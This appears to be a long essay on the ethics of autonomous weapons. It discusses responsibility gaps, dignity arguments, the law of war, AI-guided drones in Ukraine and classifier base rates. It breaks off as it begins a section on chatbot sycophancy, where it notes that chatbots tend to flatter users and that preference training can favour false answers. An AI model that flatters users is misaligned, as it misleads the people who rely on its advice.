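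If Sparrow is right about the drone, there was no responsibility gap in Zaporizhzhia. In *Faster, not wiser*, Luke Moffett (2026) disagrees with Sparrow about whether to call it a lethal autonomous weapon, describing the attack as the first reported use of such weapons against civilians. But he writes that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime, and the defendants would be the people who chose that type of target.

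### Whether someone can answer for the weapon

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, begin their reply with the child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa, armed them and led them out to kill. Simpson and Müller see no gap in responsibility, because Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for what the children did. The same reasoning holds when the task is legitimate. Someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent.

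Simpson and Müller accept that gaps in responsibility exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered James Bulger, a British toddler. If their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But nobody had armed the boys and sent them out, whereas somebody always arms and sends out a weapon. This answers Sparrow's comparison well, but it doesn't settle whether a commander is responsible if he had every reason to trust the weapon and so was not negligent.

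For that case Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering the idea of a *tolerance level*, which is how reliable a system has to be, given its cost, its benefits and who bears the risk if it fails. Suppose a bridge collapses. If someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector as well. But if the bridge fell after rain of a kind that comes once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough for that could do more good elsewhere.

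For some products, a single failure is little evidence that the product is unacceptable. Suppose the malaria drug mefloquine is acceptable as long as no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinates. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug exceeds that rate, so a regulator has to look at the rate among everyone who took it. If that rate is acceptable, the company is still responsible for the harm and may owe the patient compensation, but it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

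Simpson and Müller would treat autonomous weapons in the same way. Public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build the weapon to meet it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their part and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. This leaves a smaller responsibility gap than the one Sparrow described, and Simpson and Müller think a just army can accept it.

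The civilians might object that they never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller answer that civilians in a war are already at risk from human soldiers. They argue that autonomous weapons are acceptable only if a force that includes them puts civilians at less risk than human soldiers alone would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows.

Simpson and Müller use invented policies to show why it matters who gets the benefit. In their example, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which makes 40 expected deaths. One policy halves everybody's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. That leaves 11 expected deaths, one in the large group and ten in the small one, but it is unfair because a million people face five times their original risk for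 the sake of the others. A third policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves ten expected deaths. It is unequal, but nobody is worse off. Autonomous weapons that met the two conditions would be like the third policy, with the attacking side's soldiers in the group that faces no risk and the civilians in the group that faces a reduced one.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argues against this kind of comparison. He argues that nobody can justify deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten enemy fighters by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. He thinks we can reasonably expect perfect conduct from soldiers, even though they seldom achieve it, because they are free to hold their fire. He is also unpersuaded by civilians who say they would rather face robots than badly trained troops, since they are choosing between two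 threats they did nothing to bring about. This last point seems right, but if somebody is going to attack the area anyway, the civilians still have good reason to want the safer weapon, whether or not their preference counts as consent.

Simpson and Müller's scheme is less convincing for the case Sparrow started with. For simplicity, they divide people into combatants, whom a weapon may attack, and non-combatants, whom it may not. The column of soldiers in Sparrow's case are combatants who have surrendered, and he points out that machines find it hard to recognise people who are out of the fight. A badly wounded man lying alone may look exactly like a man waiting in ambush. If the weapon killed him, his death would not count towards a tolerance level that covered only civilians.

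A commander can also take on responsibility by using a weapon whose error rate he knows. If tests show that it attacks the wrong object twice in every 100 launches, he can't tell which launches will go wrong, but he decides where and when to launch and whether the target is worth the risk. That seems to be enough control for him to answer for the result, as a gunner does. The error rate may be misleading, because a weapon that did well in desert tests may do much worse in a town. But a commander who launches it in a town without knowing how it performs there is being reckless, and recklessness is an ordinary ground for blame, so his ignorance does not create a responsibility gap.

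In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens go further and suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. Punishing that officer would be fairer because the officer agreed to it. The arrangement would do less for the relatives of someone the machine killed. Sparrow thought they should learn the reasons for the death as well as who was responsible, and an officer who signed a general undertaking months earlier may not know why the machine chose that target. The officer could also end up taking the blame for the manufacturer's mistakes.

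Together, these replies answer Sparrow's argument as it applies to weapons like the Zaporizhzhia drone. The argument would be stronger if an army gave a general-purpose AI agent a broad aim and let it decide whom to attack, because nobody could then test its error rate against a fixed list of targets. Even then, the better conclusion would be that whoever launched the agent is responsible, because launching it was reckless.

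### The soldiers in the argument

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who perceives the world accurately, thinks rationally, is immune to negative emotions, and reliably does what he has decided to do (Heller 2023). Psychologists have documented for decades how far real people fall short of this, especially when they are in danger and unsure what is happening. Heller concludes that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers ever have.

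In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) writes as one of those real soldiers. In August 2009 his platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Although his unit shot the wrong people, as he admits in the title, he still argues for human judgement. His experience supports Heller's description of soldiers, but he draws the opposite conclusion from it.

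Both men can be right about the facts, because tired and frightened soldiers may judge badly and machines may still judge worse. Heller's forecast is about competence and depends on sensors and software improving as expected, so it will hold in some places before others. Sparrow accepts that machines might be more reliable than people where there are few civilians, for instance in fighting submarines or aircraft. Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, part of a symposium on his article, and Heller answered his critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

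Heller's criticism does not weaken Sparrow's argument about responsibility, since a court can try a soldier who panicked. It is more of a problem for anyone who thinks victims are entitled to be killed only by someone who recognises their humanity, because few soldiers do so twenty hours into a firefight.

### The dignity argument

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro made an influential argument that nobody may hand the decision to kill to an automatic process. He starts from the right not to be killed arbitrarily, and in his view a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified. He compares the decision to a trial, where the accused has a right to have people weigh the evidence and the law, and where a program that produced the correct verdict would not be an acceptable substitute.

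Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that a human being somewhere should make the decision to use lethal force and so take responsibility for each life lost. He called on states to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal robots until they had agreed on rules. Heyns (2017) later called the new situation "death by algorithm" and wanted the debate to cover law enforcement as well as war.

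The most detailed recent version of this argument, Christine Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), is about courts and hospitals. Susienka argues that a person who faces a life sentence, or who learns that an insurer will not pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. It is part of what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect people are due simply because they are people.

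Susienka stresses that this is different from a responsibility gap, because a judge is already answerable for the defendant's sentence. If the judge merely reports what a machine recommended, the defendant loses something even if the recommendation was right and nobody is to blame. She also denies that equal treatment is enough. A court that sent every defendant to the same unbiased machine would treat them equally, but in her view it would recognise none of them.

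Her argument does not transfer easily to weapons, which she is careful to treat separately, because it depends on the duties that judges have to defendants and doctors have to patients. A soldier has no such duty to an enemy soldier. The law of war lets him kill a sleeping conscript for wearing the enemy's uniform, regardless of what the conscript has done. This also makes Asaro's comparison with a trial rather loose. The law protects an enemy soldier if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and it protects civilians from direct attack. If a machine could reliably recognise all of these people, they would have most of the protection the law gives them. Anyone who thinks they are due more has to explain why human soldiers need not provide it.

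Sparrow looks for an explanation in Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972). Nagel held that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, we must do to them as persons and not merely as parts of a situation. Sparrow first suggests that an autonomous weapon breaks this relation, because nobody decides whether the particular target should live or die. But he then objects that if the weapon is only a tool, the relation is between the victim and the officer who launched it, and that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates rarely knows whom she is killing either.

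### Mines, artillery, judges and doctors

Landmines are the hardest comparison for defenders of the dignity argument. An anti-personnel mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after the soldier who buried it has left. The objection that nobody considered the victim therefore applies even more strongly to mines than to autonomous weapons. Sparrow accepted this in 2007 and counted it as part of what is wrong with mines. That conclusion is not absurd, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty. However, the treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, and hardly anyone objects to those on grounds of dignity, even though they can kill the people inside the tank.

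Artillery is a harder case for the dignity argument because nearly everyone accepts it. Simpson and Müller remark that only someone who longs for an idealised medieval chivalry would reject it. A gunner who shells a crossroads does not know who is there, but somebody has thought about that crossroads on that afternoon and judged that the people there are probably soldiers. An officer who sends a weapon to search 200 square kilometres for two days has given much less thought to who will be at any particular place and time. If this is the difference that matters, the dignity argument supports tight limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may search, but not a ban on all autonomous weapons.

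Sparrow ends up relying on how people see killing by robots. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill, and compares using robots to kill with mutilating enemy corpses. Mutilation is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes the dead no pain. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and he argues that sending a robot to kill is contemptuous by present conventions.

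Simpson and Müller had already replied that conventions change. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines at first and then got used to them. That example is a poor guide to how people will feel about machines that hunt them, and Simpson and Müller admit that nobody can know whether people will get used to autonomous weapons too. But they have identified a real weakness. If using these weapons is wrong because of what most people take it to express, it could stop being wrong within a generation, even if the victims still die in the same way.

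The responsibility and dignity arguments are easier to tell apart when a judge copies a risk score than with any weapon. Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to Susienka, it has wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, although its owner disputes many of the criticisms. She writes that its makers did not mean courts to rely on it alone, but courts frequently have. If a program were accurate and fair, and a judge signed whatever it recommended, there would be no responsibility gap, because the judge's name would be on the order and the defendant could appeal. The dignity argument would still apply, because nobody would have thought about the man being sent to prison.

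The defendant might reasonably ask what he has lost if a more careful judge would have given him the same six years. A more careful judge might have noticed something the program could not record, but that is a point about accuracy. A better answer is that a sentence is more than a prediction. In passing it, a judge tells him, on behalf of the people he lives among, that he did wrong and how seriously, and a judge who has not formed a view about that cannot say it sincerely. Susienka's further claim that probabilities reveal nothing about an individual case is too strong, because a defendant from a group that rarely reoffends has good reason to want the judge to know it.

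The same problem arises in a headquarters where a program ranks targets. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that people who act on a decision-support system's output still respect those affected, to the extent that they make the decision themselves. By Susienka's standard, an officer who approves the top target on the list without considering it has not really made the decision.

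Doctors routinely follow algorithms, often with no loss to the patient. When a formula calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight and kidney function, she wants the right number and has no reason to care whether her doctor agonised over it. Choosing between a treatment that may give her an extra year and one that will leave her well enough to travel is different, because the answer depends on what she values. Susienka wants the doctor to adopt the recommendation as her own judgement about this patient, which seems a fair demand in such a case. The dignity argument is most persuasive where no calculation could settle the question, or where the decision condemns someone, as a criminal sentence does.

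### Lawful weapons and a more violent world

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that these weapons could spare people the moral burden of killing. If the weapons could reliably obey the laws of war, fewer young soldiers and drone pilots would have to make life-and-death decisions, and fewer would come home with psychological harm or guilt. That would be a real benefit, but a country may also become more willing to kill if its citizens suffer less from doing it.

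In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz complains that years of work on the responsibility gap have largely become a technical exercise in building "responsible" systems that comply with the law of war. She thinks that work is important, but that what is lawful is not always ethical. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes it to imply a relation in which people answer to one another as human beings and do not treat those they attack as data points. She proposes asking whether present practice is likely to "propel us into a more violent future" instead of asking what would make the weapons legally compliant.

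The origin of a word does not determine what responsibility requires, but her question is still a good one, because an army could satisfy every legal test for each attack and still do more harm overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human force makes 100 attacks in a month and each has a 5% chance of killing a civilian. If autonomous weapons cut the chance to 2% but the army now makes 400 attacks, the expected number of dead civilians rises from five to eight. Simpson and Müller's first condition would rule this out if regulators applied it to the whole war, but not if they tested only the weapon. Simpson and Müller also call it a serious worry that such weapons may make the resort to war too likely.

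There is some reason to expect autonomy to lead to more attacks. Sparrow notes that remotely piloted drones need so much satellite and radio capacity that only a limited number can fly at once, and autonomy would remove that limit. But he also argues that remotely piloted drones already make war more likely, because they put none of the attacker's troops at risk, so much of Schwarz's concern applies to them too. Whether autonomy leads to more attacks is also a question of fact, and the growth in military spending and armed conflict that Schwarz describes does not establish that autonomy is the cause.

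### When the person advised is the one who decides

A man who asks a chatbot whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother leaves no responsibility gap, because he decides whether to phone his brother and answers for that decision. The company that made the chatbot may share the responsibility if the advice was bad, and Simpson and Müller's comparison with drugs fits well here. The proportion of flattering answers across thousands of users can show that a chatbot is defective, though a single flattering answer cannot. Developers know that their models tend to flatter, so they cannot claim that it was unforeseeable. But a tolerable level of flattery is much harder to specify than a tolerable level of hallucination.

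The dignity argument applies even when a man asks a chatbot about his own conduct, because the verdict is also about his brother, who has not told his side. Susienka's argument rests on the duties that people already have to each other, and she names relationships, along with liberty and health, as matters that probably need protection from AI judgements. A man owes his brother some thought before he gives up on him. If he adopts the chatbot's verdict without that thought, he treats his brother somewhat as the judge who copies the score treats the defendant, though the stakes are lower because nobody goes to prison. His brother would have the same complaint if the man had let a friend or a horoscope decide, so the fault is that the man did not think about it himself.

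Susienka also argues that people who hand over their moral decisions damage their own dignity. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that people flourish by helping to form the values they live under, and that democracy breaks down when they lose their sense of "effective responsibility". A judge who must apply a harsh law to the person in front of her keeps asking whether the law is right. People who let a machine infer what they want and act on it may stop asking such questions. Those who consult AI instead of each other may also lose some of their goodwill towards other people.

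This applies to chatbot users more directly than anything in Sparrow or Asaro, but it is partly a prediction about what happens to people over time, which only evidence can test. It also does not justify a ban like the one critics want for weapons, because the man chose to ask and can ignore the answer. Susienka would let people choose an AI judge, for example because human courts have treated them unfairly. If a defendant may let a machine decide about his liberty, it is hard to see why a man may not ask one about a family quarrel. The brother has a stronger complaint than the man, because he had no say in whether to ask the chatbot.

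## What a weapon decides when it selects a target

Whether a commander can answer for an autonomous weapon depends partly on which decisions he left to it. Armed forces divide an attack into a *targeting cycle* of six steps: finding something that may be a target, identifying it, tracking it, deciding whether to attack, striking, and assessing the result. Software now does some of the work at every step, but much more at some steps than at others.

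### From finding to assessing

Finding a target used to take soldiers with binoculars and analysts who watched hours of video. In Ukraine, software now searches drone footage, analyses sound from acoustic sensors and reads intercepted Russian messages. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that AI has replaced 99% of the human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. The study, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

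A recognition program identifies an object by comparing its image with patterns learned from labelled pictures, then returns a label with a score, such as "tank, 87%". CSIS found that these programs could recognise equipment from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and says they can detect camouflaged equipment that people miss. However, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). After Ukrainian drones raided Russian airbases in 2025, Russian crews put tyres and new paint on their aircraft so that they would no longer match the stored images.

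Software has its clearest advantage in tracking. A pilot who steers by video loses the picture when jamming cuts the radio link, often in the last seconds, but an onboard program can track the target and steer towards it without the link. According to CSIS, this raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The gain may be smaller, because a Ukrainian official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* put the hit rate of manually flown drones at 30–50% in 2024. All these figures measure how often a drone reached the object somebody had chosen, not whether that object was the right one to attack.

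CSIS, whose account runs to about the end of 2024, found that Ukrainian forces still left the decision to attack to people. Militaries had delegated that decision to air defence systems long before. According to *Warfare*, Israel's Iron Dome detects a rocket by radar and uses its direction and speed to determine whether to fire. Little judgement is lost there, since such rockets cannot surrender and have no civilian use.

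Selecting a target involves deciding what kinds of object the force may attack, whether a particular object is one of them, and whether to attack it now, given who is nearby. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement across the whole process and to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. This proposal has considerable merit, because a careful choice of area and target type may prevent more deaths than a hurried glance at a screen. But people who make that choice in the morning cannot know who will be near a target, such as a petrol pump, in the afternoon.

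The strike is the least controversial step to automate, and guided missiles have steered themselves for decades. Assessing the result is easier to overlook. Somebody used to watch from an aircraft or a second drone and report what the weapon had hit. A drone that explodes on impact without a radio link sends back no information, so its crew may never learn that it hit the wrong thing. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst cited by Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, thinks Russia makes up for this by studying the footage that civilians post of the damage.

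### What drones in Ukraine now do

In the best-documented use of AI in these attacks, a pilot chooses the target and the AI completes the attack. This use spread quickly. Ukraine began buying its first 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described drones that needed an operator to identify the target. That November, Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) included a pilot's account of a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. The pilot, whose call sign is Mex, said the strike would have been impossible without AI guidance. By July 2026, the guidance had reached fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys far behind the front, according to Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*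 (2026). Varenikova (2026) reported for the New York Times that Ukrainian interceptors had also made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones.

It is harder to establish that a drone picked its own target, as with the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against lorries. Russian military channels acknowledge systematic losses to it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, so the strikes are real. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report on Modern Ghana, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the drone's guidance lets it select a target independently once it is in Russian-held territory. France 24 examined 13 videos of strikes and placed nine of them more than 80 kilometres behind the front. But a video of a drone hitting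 a lorry does not usually show whether a person was steering, let alone who or what picked the lorry. The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia drone is stronger because investigators recovered the computer with the target types on it.

More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. They meant weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike, all without a pilot. The definition used here is less strict, and the Zaporizhzhia drone met it.

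The most recent reports describe less discriminating weapons. Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, according to Kryzhanivska, who adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using computer boards that cost about $100. Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, cites a Financial Times report that a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre the next day and killed at least four people, and that another killed one person in a block of flats. In the same article, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says that a jammed drone of this type keeps looking for a target while it has fuel or, under a different program, strikes anywhere. He says in Stanovych (2026), *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*, that jamming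 can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them. Beskrestnov works for one of the two governments at war, and none of these reports establishes that software, rather than a person, picked the shopping centre.

Manufacturers' claims deserve more caution. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones advertises a module that gives "precise targeting even if communication is lost". The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace reportedly trained its Cheongeom anti-tank missile on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, calculate that 800,000 frames amount to less than ten hours of film, and doubt that this is enough for a weapon that will probably kill a vehicle's crew. Hours of film are a rough measure, since a program learns more from 800,000 varied pictures than from ten hours of footage of the same field. But the doubt is fair, because the number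 of frames does not show how often the missile picks the wrong vehicle.

Lancelot Systems, a German company, told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. A certainty score is the model's estimate of its own reliability, so it is evidence of accuracy only if someone has checked how often objects scored at 80% were identified correctly.

Nearly all of these examples concern vehicles, buildings or other drones, but Varenikova reports that some systems can single out soldiers. Small Wars Journal discusses a one-off test in which drones reportedly killed soldiers without a person confirming the target. Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, though the drone's maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, wants to change them.

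### What the law of war asks of an attacker

The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and to take precautions. The fullest statement of these duties is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Engineers can measure only part of what each duty requires.

For *distinction*, engineers can measure how often a program correctly labels a tank. People are harder to classify because their legal status depends on what they do. The law protects a soldier once he clearly shows that he wants to surrender, as long as he makes no hostile move and does not try to escape. Engineers can test whether a program recognises raised hands, but soldiers also surrender by throwing down a rifle, waving a bandage or lying still, and some pretend to surrender. A Russian prisoner quoted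 by CSIS saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A soldier in his position may only be able to surrender to a drone. A pilot who is watching can break off, but if the link has gone and the software has locked on to him, raising his hands won't stop the attack unless somebody has built in a check for that.

A farmer who carries a rifle against thieves presents the opposite difficulty. He is a civilian, and loses his protection only while he takes a direct part in the fighting. At dawn, through a thermal camera, he may look exactly like a fighter walking to his position. He differs from the fighter in what he has been doing and what he intends to do. A picture does not show this, though watching him for a week might help. Testing the software is also harder, because somebody has to label the farmer correctly beforehand. If the labellers guess from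 the same pictures, the test measures only whether the program's guesses match theirs. The treaty requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not set a percentage at which doubt begins.

The rule of *proportionality* forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage, and counts only an advantage that is "concrete and direct". If the farmer is standing next to an ammunition lorry, software can estimate the blast radius and his chance of dying, perhaps better than an officer can. The value of destroying the lorry is less certain, because it depends on whether the battalion it supplies will attack tomorrow or is about to withdraw. Even if both were known, there is no common unit for comparing them. A developer could train a program on past decisions by experienced officers and measure how often it agreed with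 them, but agreement would not show that the officers had been right. It is also unclear whether the surrendering soldier's death would count if he were beside the lorry, because nobody may attack him, but the treaty's rule on excessive harm mentions only civilians.

The duty to take *precautions* requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Much of this can leave a record, such as how long the drone circled, whether it viewed the target from a second angle, and how large a warhead it carried. No sensor measures whether the attacker did everything feasible, because that depends on the danger and the time available. Machines have an advantage here, since a drone can circle until the farmer has walked away, or fly close enough to see a soldier's hands, without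 risking a pilot. But no one can call off an attack by a drone that has no antenna.

People decide how a drone will respond to jamming long before it flies, and that decision can include a precaution or omit one. The Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar it is homing in on goes silent. Someone who programs a drone to hit whatever lies beneath it when jammed has made the opposite choice, which better image recognition would not correct.

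### Why 95% accuracy is not enough

A *classifier* is a program that sorts its inputs into categories. Suppose an army uses one to identify combatants in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants, and it correctly classifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. It flags 95 of the 100 combatants, but also 5% of the 9,900 civilians, which is 495 people. Only 95 of the 590 people flagged, or 16%, are combatants. If the army attacked everyone flagged, it would kill about five civilians for every combatant.

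The trouble comes from how rare combatants are in the town. If *p* is their share of the population and *a* is the classifier's accuracy for each group, the share of flagged people who really are combatants is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

In a trench system where 9,900 of the 10,000 people are combatants, the same program would flag 9,405 combatants and five civilians. A splendid test result from the trenches therefore tells a commander very little about how the program will do in the town. There, it would need to be far more accurate:

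| Accuracy for each group | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |

Higher accuracy would fix this error, and a second check would help. If another program with the same accuracy but unrelated mistakes examined everyone the first had flagged, about 90 combatants and 25 civilians would still be flagged, so 78% of them would be combatants. In practice, the mistakes would often be related. If one program mistakes a farmer with a rifle for a combatant, the other probably will too, and so might the person looking at the screen.

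Even a perfectly accurate classifier would not weigh civilian deaths against the value of killing a combatant. Suppose it identifies all 100 combatants without a mistake, and one of them, a lorry driver, is at supper with his wife and three children. The commander knows exactly who is in the room, but a sharper camera could not settle whether killing the driver would justify killing the other four.

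Somebody may nevertheless do part of the weighing in advance, by choosing the score at which the weapon attacks. Let *V* be the value of hitting a combatant, *C* the badness of killing a civilian, and *s* the probability that the person is a combatant. If these are the only considerations, attacking is worthwhile when *sV* is greater than (1 − *s*)*C*. A threshold of 90% then implies that killing a civilian is nine times as bad as hitting a combatant is good. The engineer who set the threshold may never have thought of it this way. The same ratio would apply to a lorry driver and a general unless someone had programmed the weapon to treat them differently. The threshold also doesn't account for the family at the table, because it concerns only the doubt about who the target is.

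### Arkin's case for the machine

The best-known case for letting machines make such decisions is *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Frightened soldiers shoot too early, and angry ones take revenge for their friends. A robot would not take revenge, and because it does not have to protect itself, it can hold its fire when a soldier would not dare to. Arkin also expected robots to monitor the soldiers beside them and report abuses. Such reports could matter a good deal. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

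Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks the robot's chosen target before the robot can fire. It blocks any attack that breaks a stored rule, such as a ban on hitting hospitals. If the attack passes, the governor looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians, and still blocks the attack if the expected harm is above a limit. People set that limit according to how important the target is. The governor therefore applies a judgement that people have already made about how much civilian harm a target justifies. It does so more consistently than a tired lieutenant would, but it cannot detect when the limit is wrong for a particular case.

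He claimed that robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and he has supported a moratorium until somebody shows that they can do better. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, is more confident that such weapons will improve the ethical use of force, if their makers design them responsibly and their operators are experienced and know the law.

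Much of the argument depends on those conditions. A robot without anger will not massacre a village in revenge, but it will carry out an order to massacre one, which some soldiers would refuse. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Emotion was not what made those campaigns so destructive. Arkin could correctly reply that a properly built governor would block such an order, but the government that gives the order also chooses whether to install the governor. A program that makes jammed drones strike anywhere in Kyiv acts without fear or revenge, just like the robots Arkin imagined.

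### Ramos's mistake and what he concludes from it

Ramos had good information when he made his mistake in Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet wounded another and nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

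Ramos thinks software might have prevented this by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, so he does not object to a machine informing the decision. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little they could mistake for a target. He objects to using them in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from the context and the child's behaviour. Ramos holds that a computer only compares pixels with statistical patterns: "AI computes; it does not judge." He says that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and others believe more data and computing power will close this gap, and he disagrees. Schmidt has a stake in the question because the Hornet comes from a company in his group.

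Ramos's story supports his conclusion less well than he thinks. All his sources agreed, and his judgement followed them. A machine given the same reports might well have fired too, but it would have done no worse than he did. The story doesn't help Arkin much either. Ramos was under great strain, but as he tells it, he gave the order because he trusted consistent reports that were wrong, not out of panic or revenge. Removing a soldier's fear does not prevent that mistake.

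The story does favour a human decision in one respect, because he then took responsibility without being asked. But that bears on who should have authority over the decision, and his main argument is about competence. It relies on the claim that machines "structurally" cannot read a scene as people do. Recognition programs small enough to fit in a cheap drone certainly cannot at present. The claim is much less secure for larger models, which can already list the morally relevant features of a written case about as well as trained philosophers, though nobody has shown that they can do the same when observing a smoky ridge.

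### What evidence would decide between them

A fair test would show soldiers and machines the same scenes, through the same sensors and with the same time to decide, and the testers would know what each scene really contained. The scenes would need to include surrendering soldiers and armed farmers in realistic numbers, and opponents trying to deceive both the people and the machines being tested. The testers would count wrongful attacks separately from missed targets, because a machine that never fired would make no wrongful attacks but would miss every target. They would then have to check whether the results held in war by comparing civilian deaths in similar attacks with and without the software.

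The published figures fall well short of this. CSIS's success rates measure how often a chosen object is hit. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is the Ukrainian officer's remark that pilots spotted targets the software missed. That favours people, but it concerns finding tanks, not telling a farmer from a fighter, and he expects the software to catch up. Bo (2025), in a reply to Heller, rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons altogether and disputes the claim that the weapons will prove far more accurate. One reason to be wary of the comparison is that people choose an autonomous weapon's training data, its target types and where it flies, so a test compares two ways of organising human decisions.

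A single trial would not force Arkin or Ramos to change his mind. Arkin could respond to a failure by saying that the next machine would do better, and Ramos could respond to a success by saying that the trial had not been chaotic enough. The think tank CNAS anticipated Arkin's response in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), when it warned against basing rules on the technology of the day. But Ramos makes the bolder claim, that no amount of data will be enough, so repeated success in realistic street fighting would count heavily against him. Arkin says only that machines could become better than soldiers, which a long run of failures would make less likely without refuting it.

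Such trials could settle much of the argument about distinction and some of that about precautions. They could not settle proportionality in the same way, because the testers would have no correct answers to score against, only the opinions of officers who may disagree.

Drones could in principle supply the field data by storing the camera's footage and the score the program gave it. But Ukraine encrypts its drones' software so that Russia cannot copy it, and a drone that works as intended destroys its computer along with the target.

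## How chatbots come to tell users what they want to hear

A drone's recognition program learns from labelled pictures, and if someone labels a tractor as a tank, another person can find the mistake. Chatbots learn partly from labels that record which of two answers a person preferred. These labels can be accurate even when the preferred answer is false.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained chatbot

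*Preference training* means training a model towards the answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. It comes late in the making of a chatbot. As OpenAI (2025) explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, its developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text, train it on examples of ideal answers, and only then train it on ratings. In its classic form, preference training has three steps:

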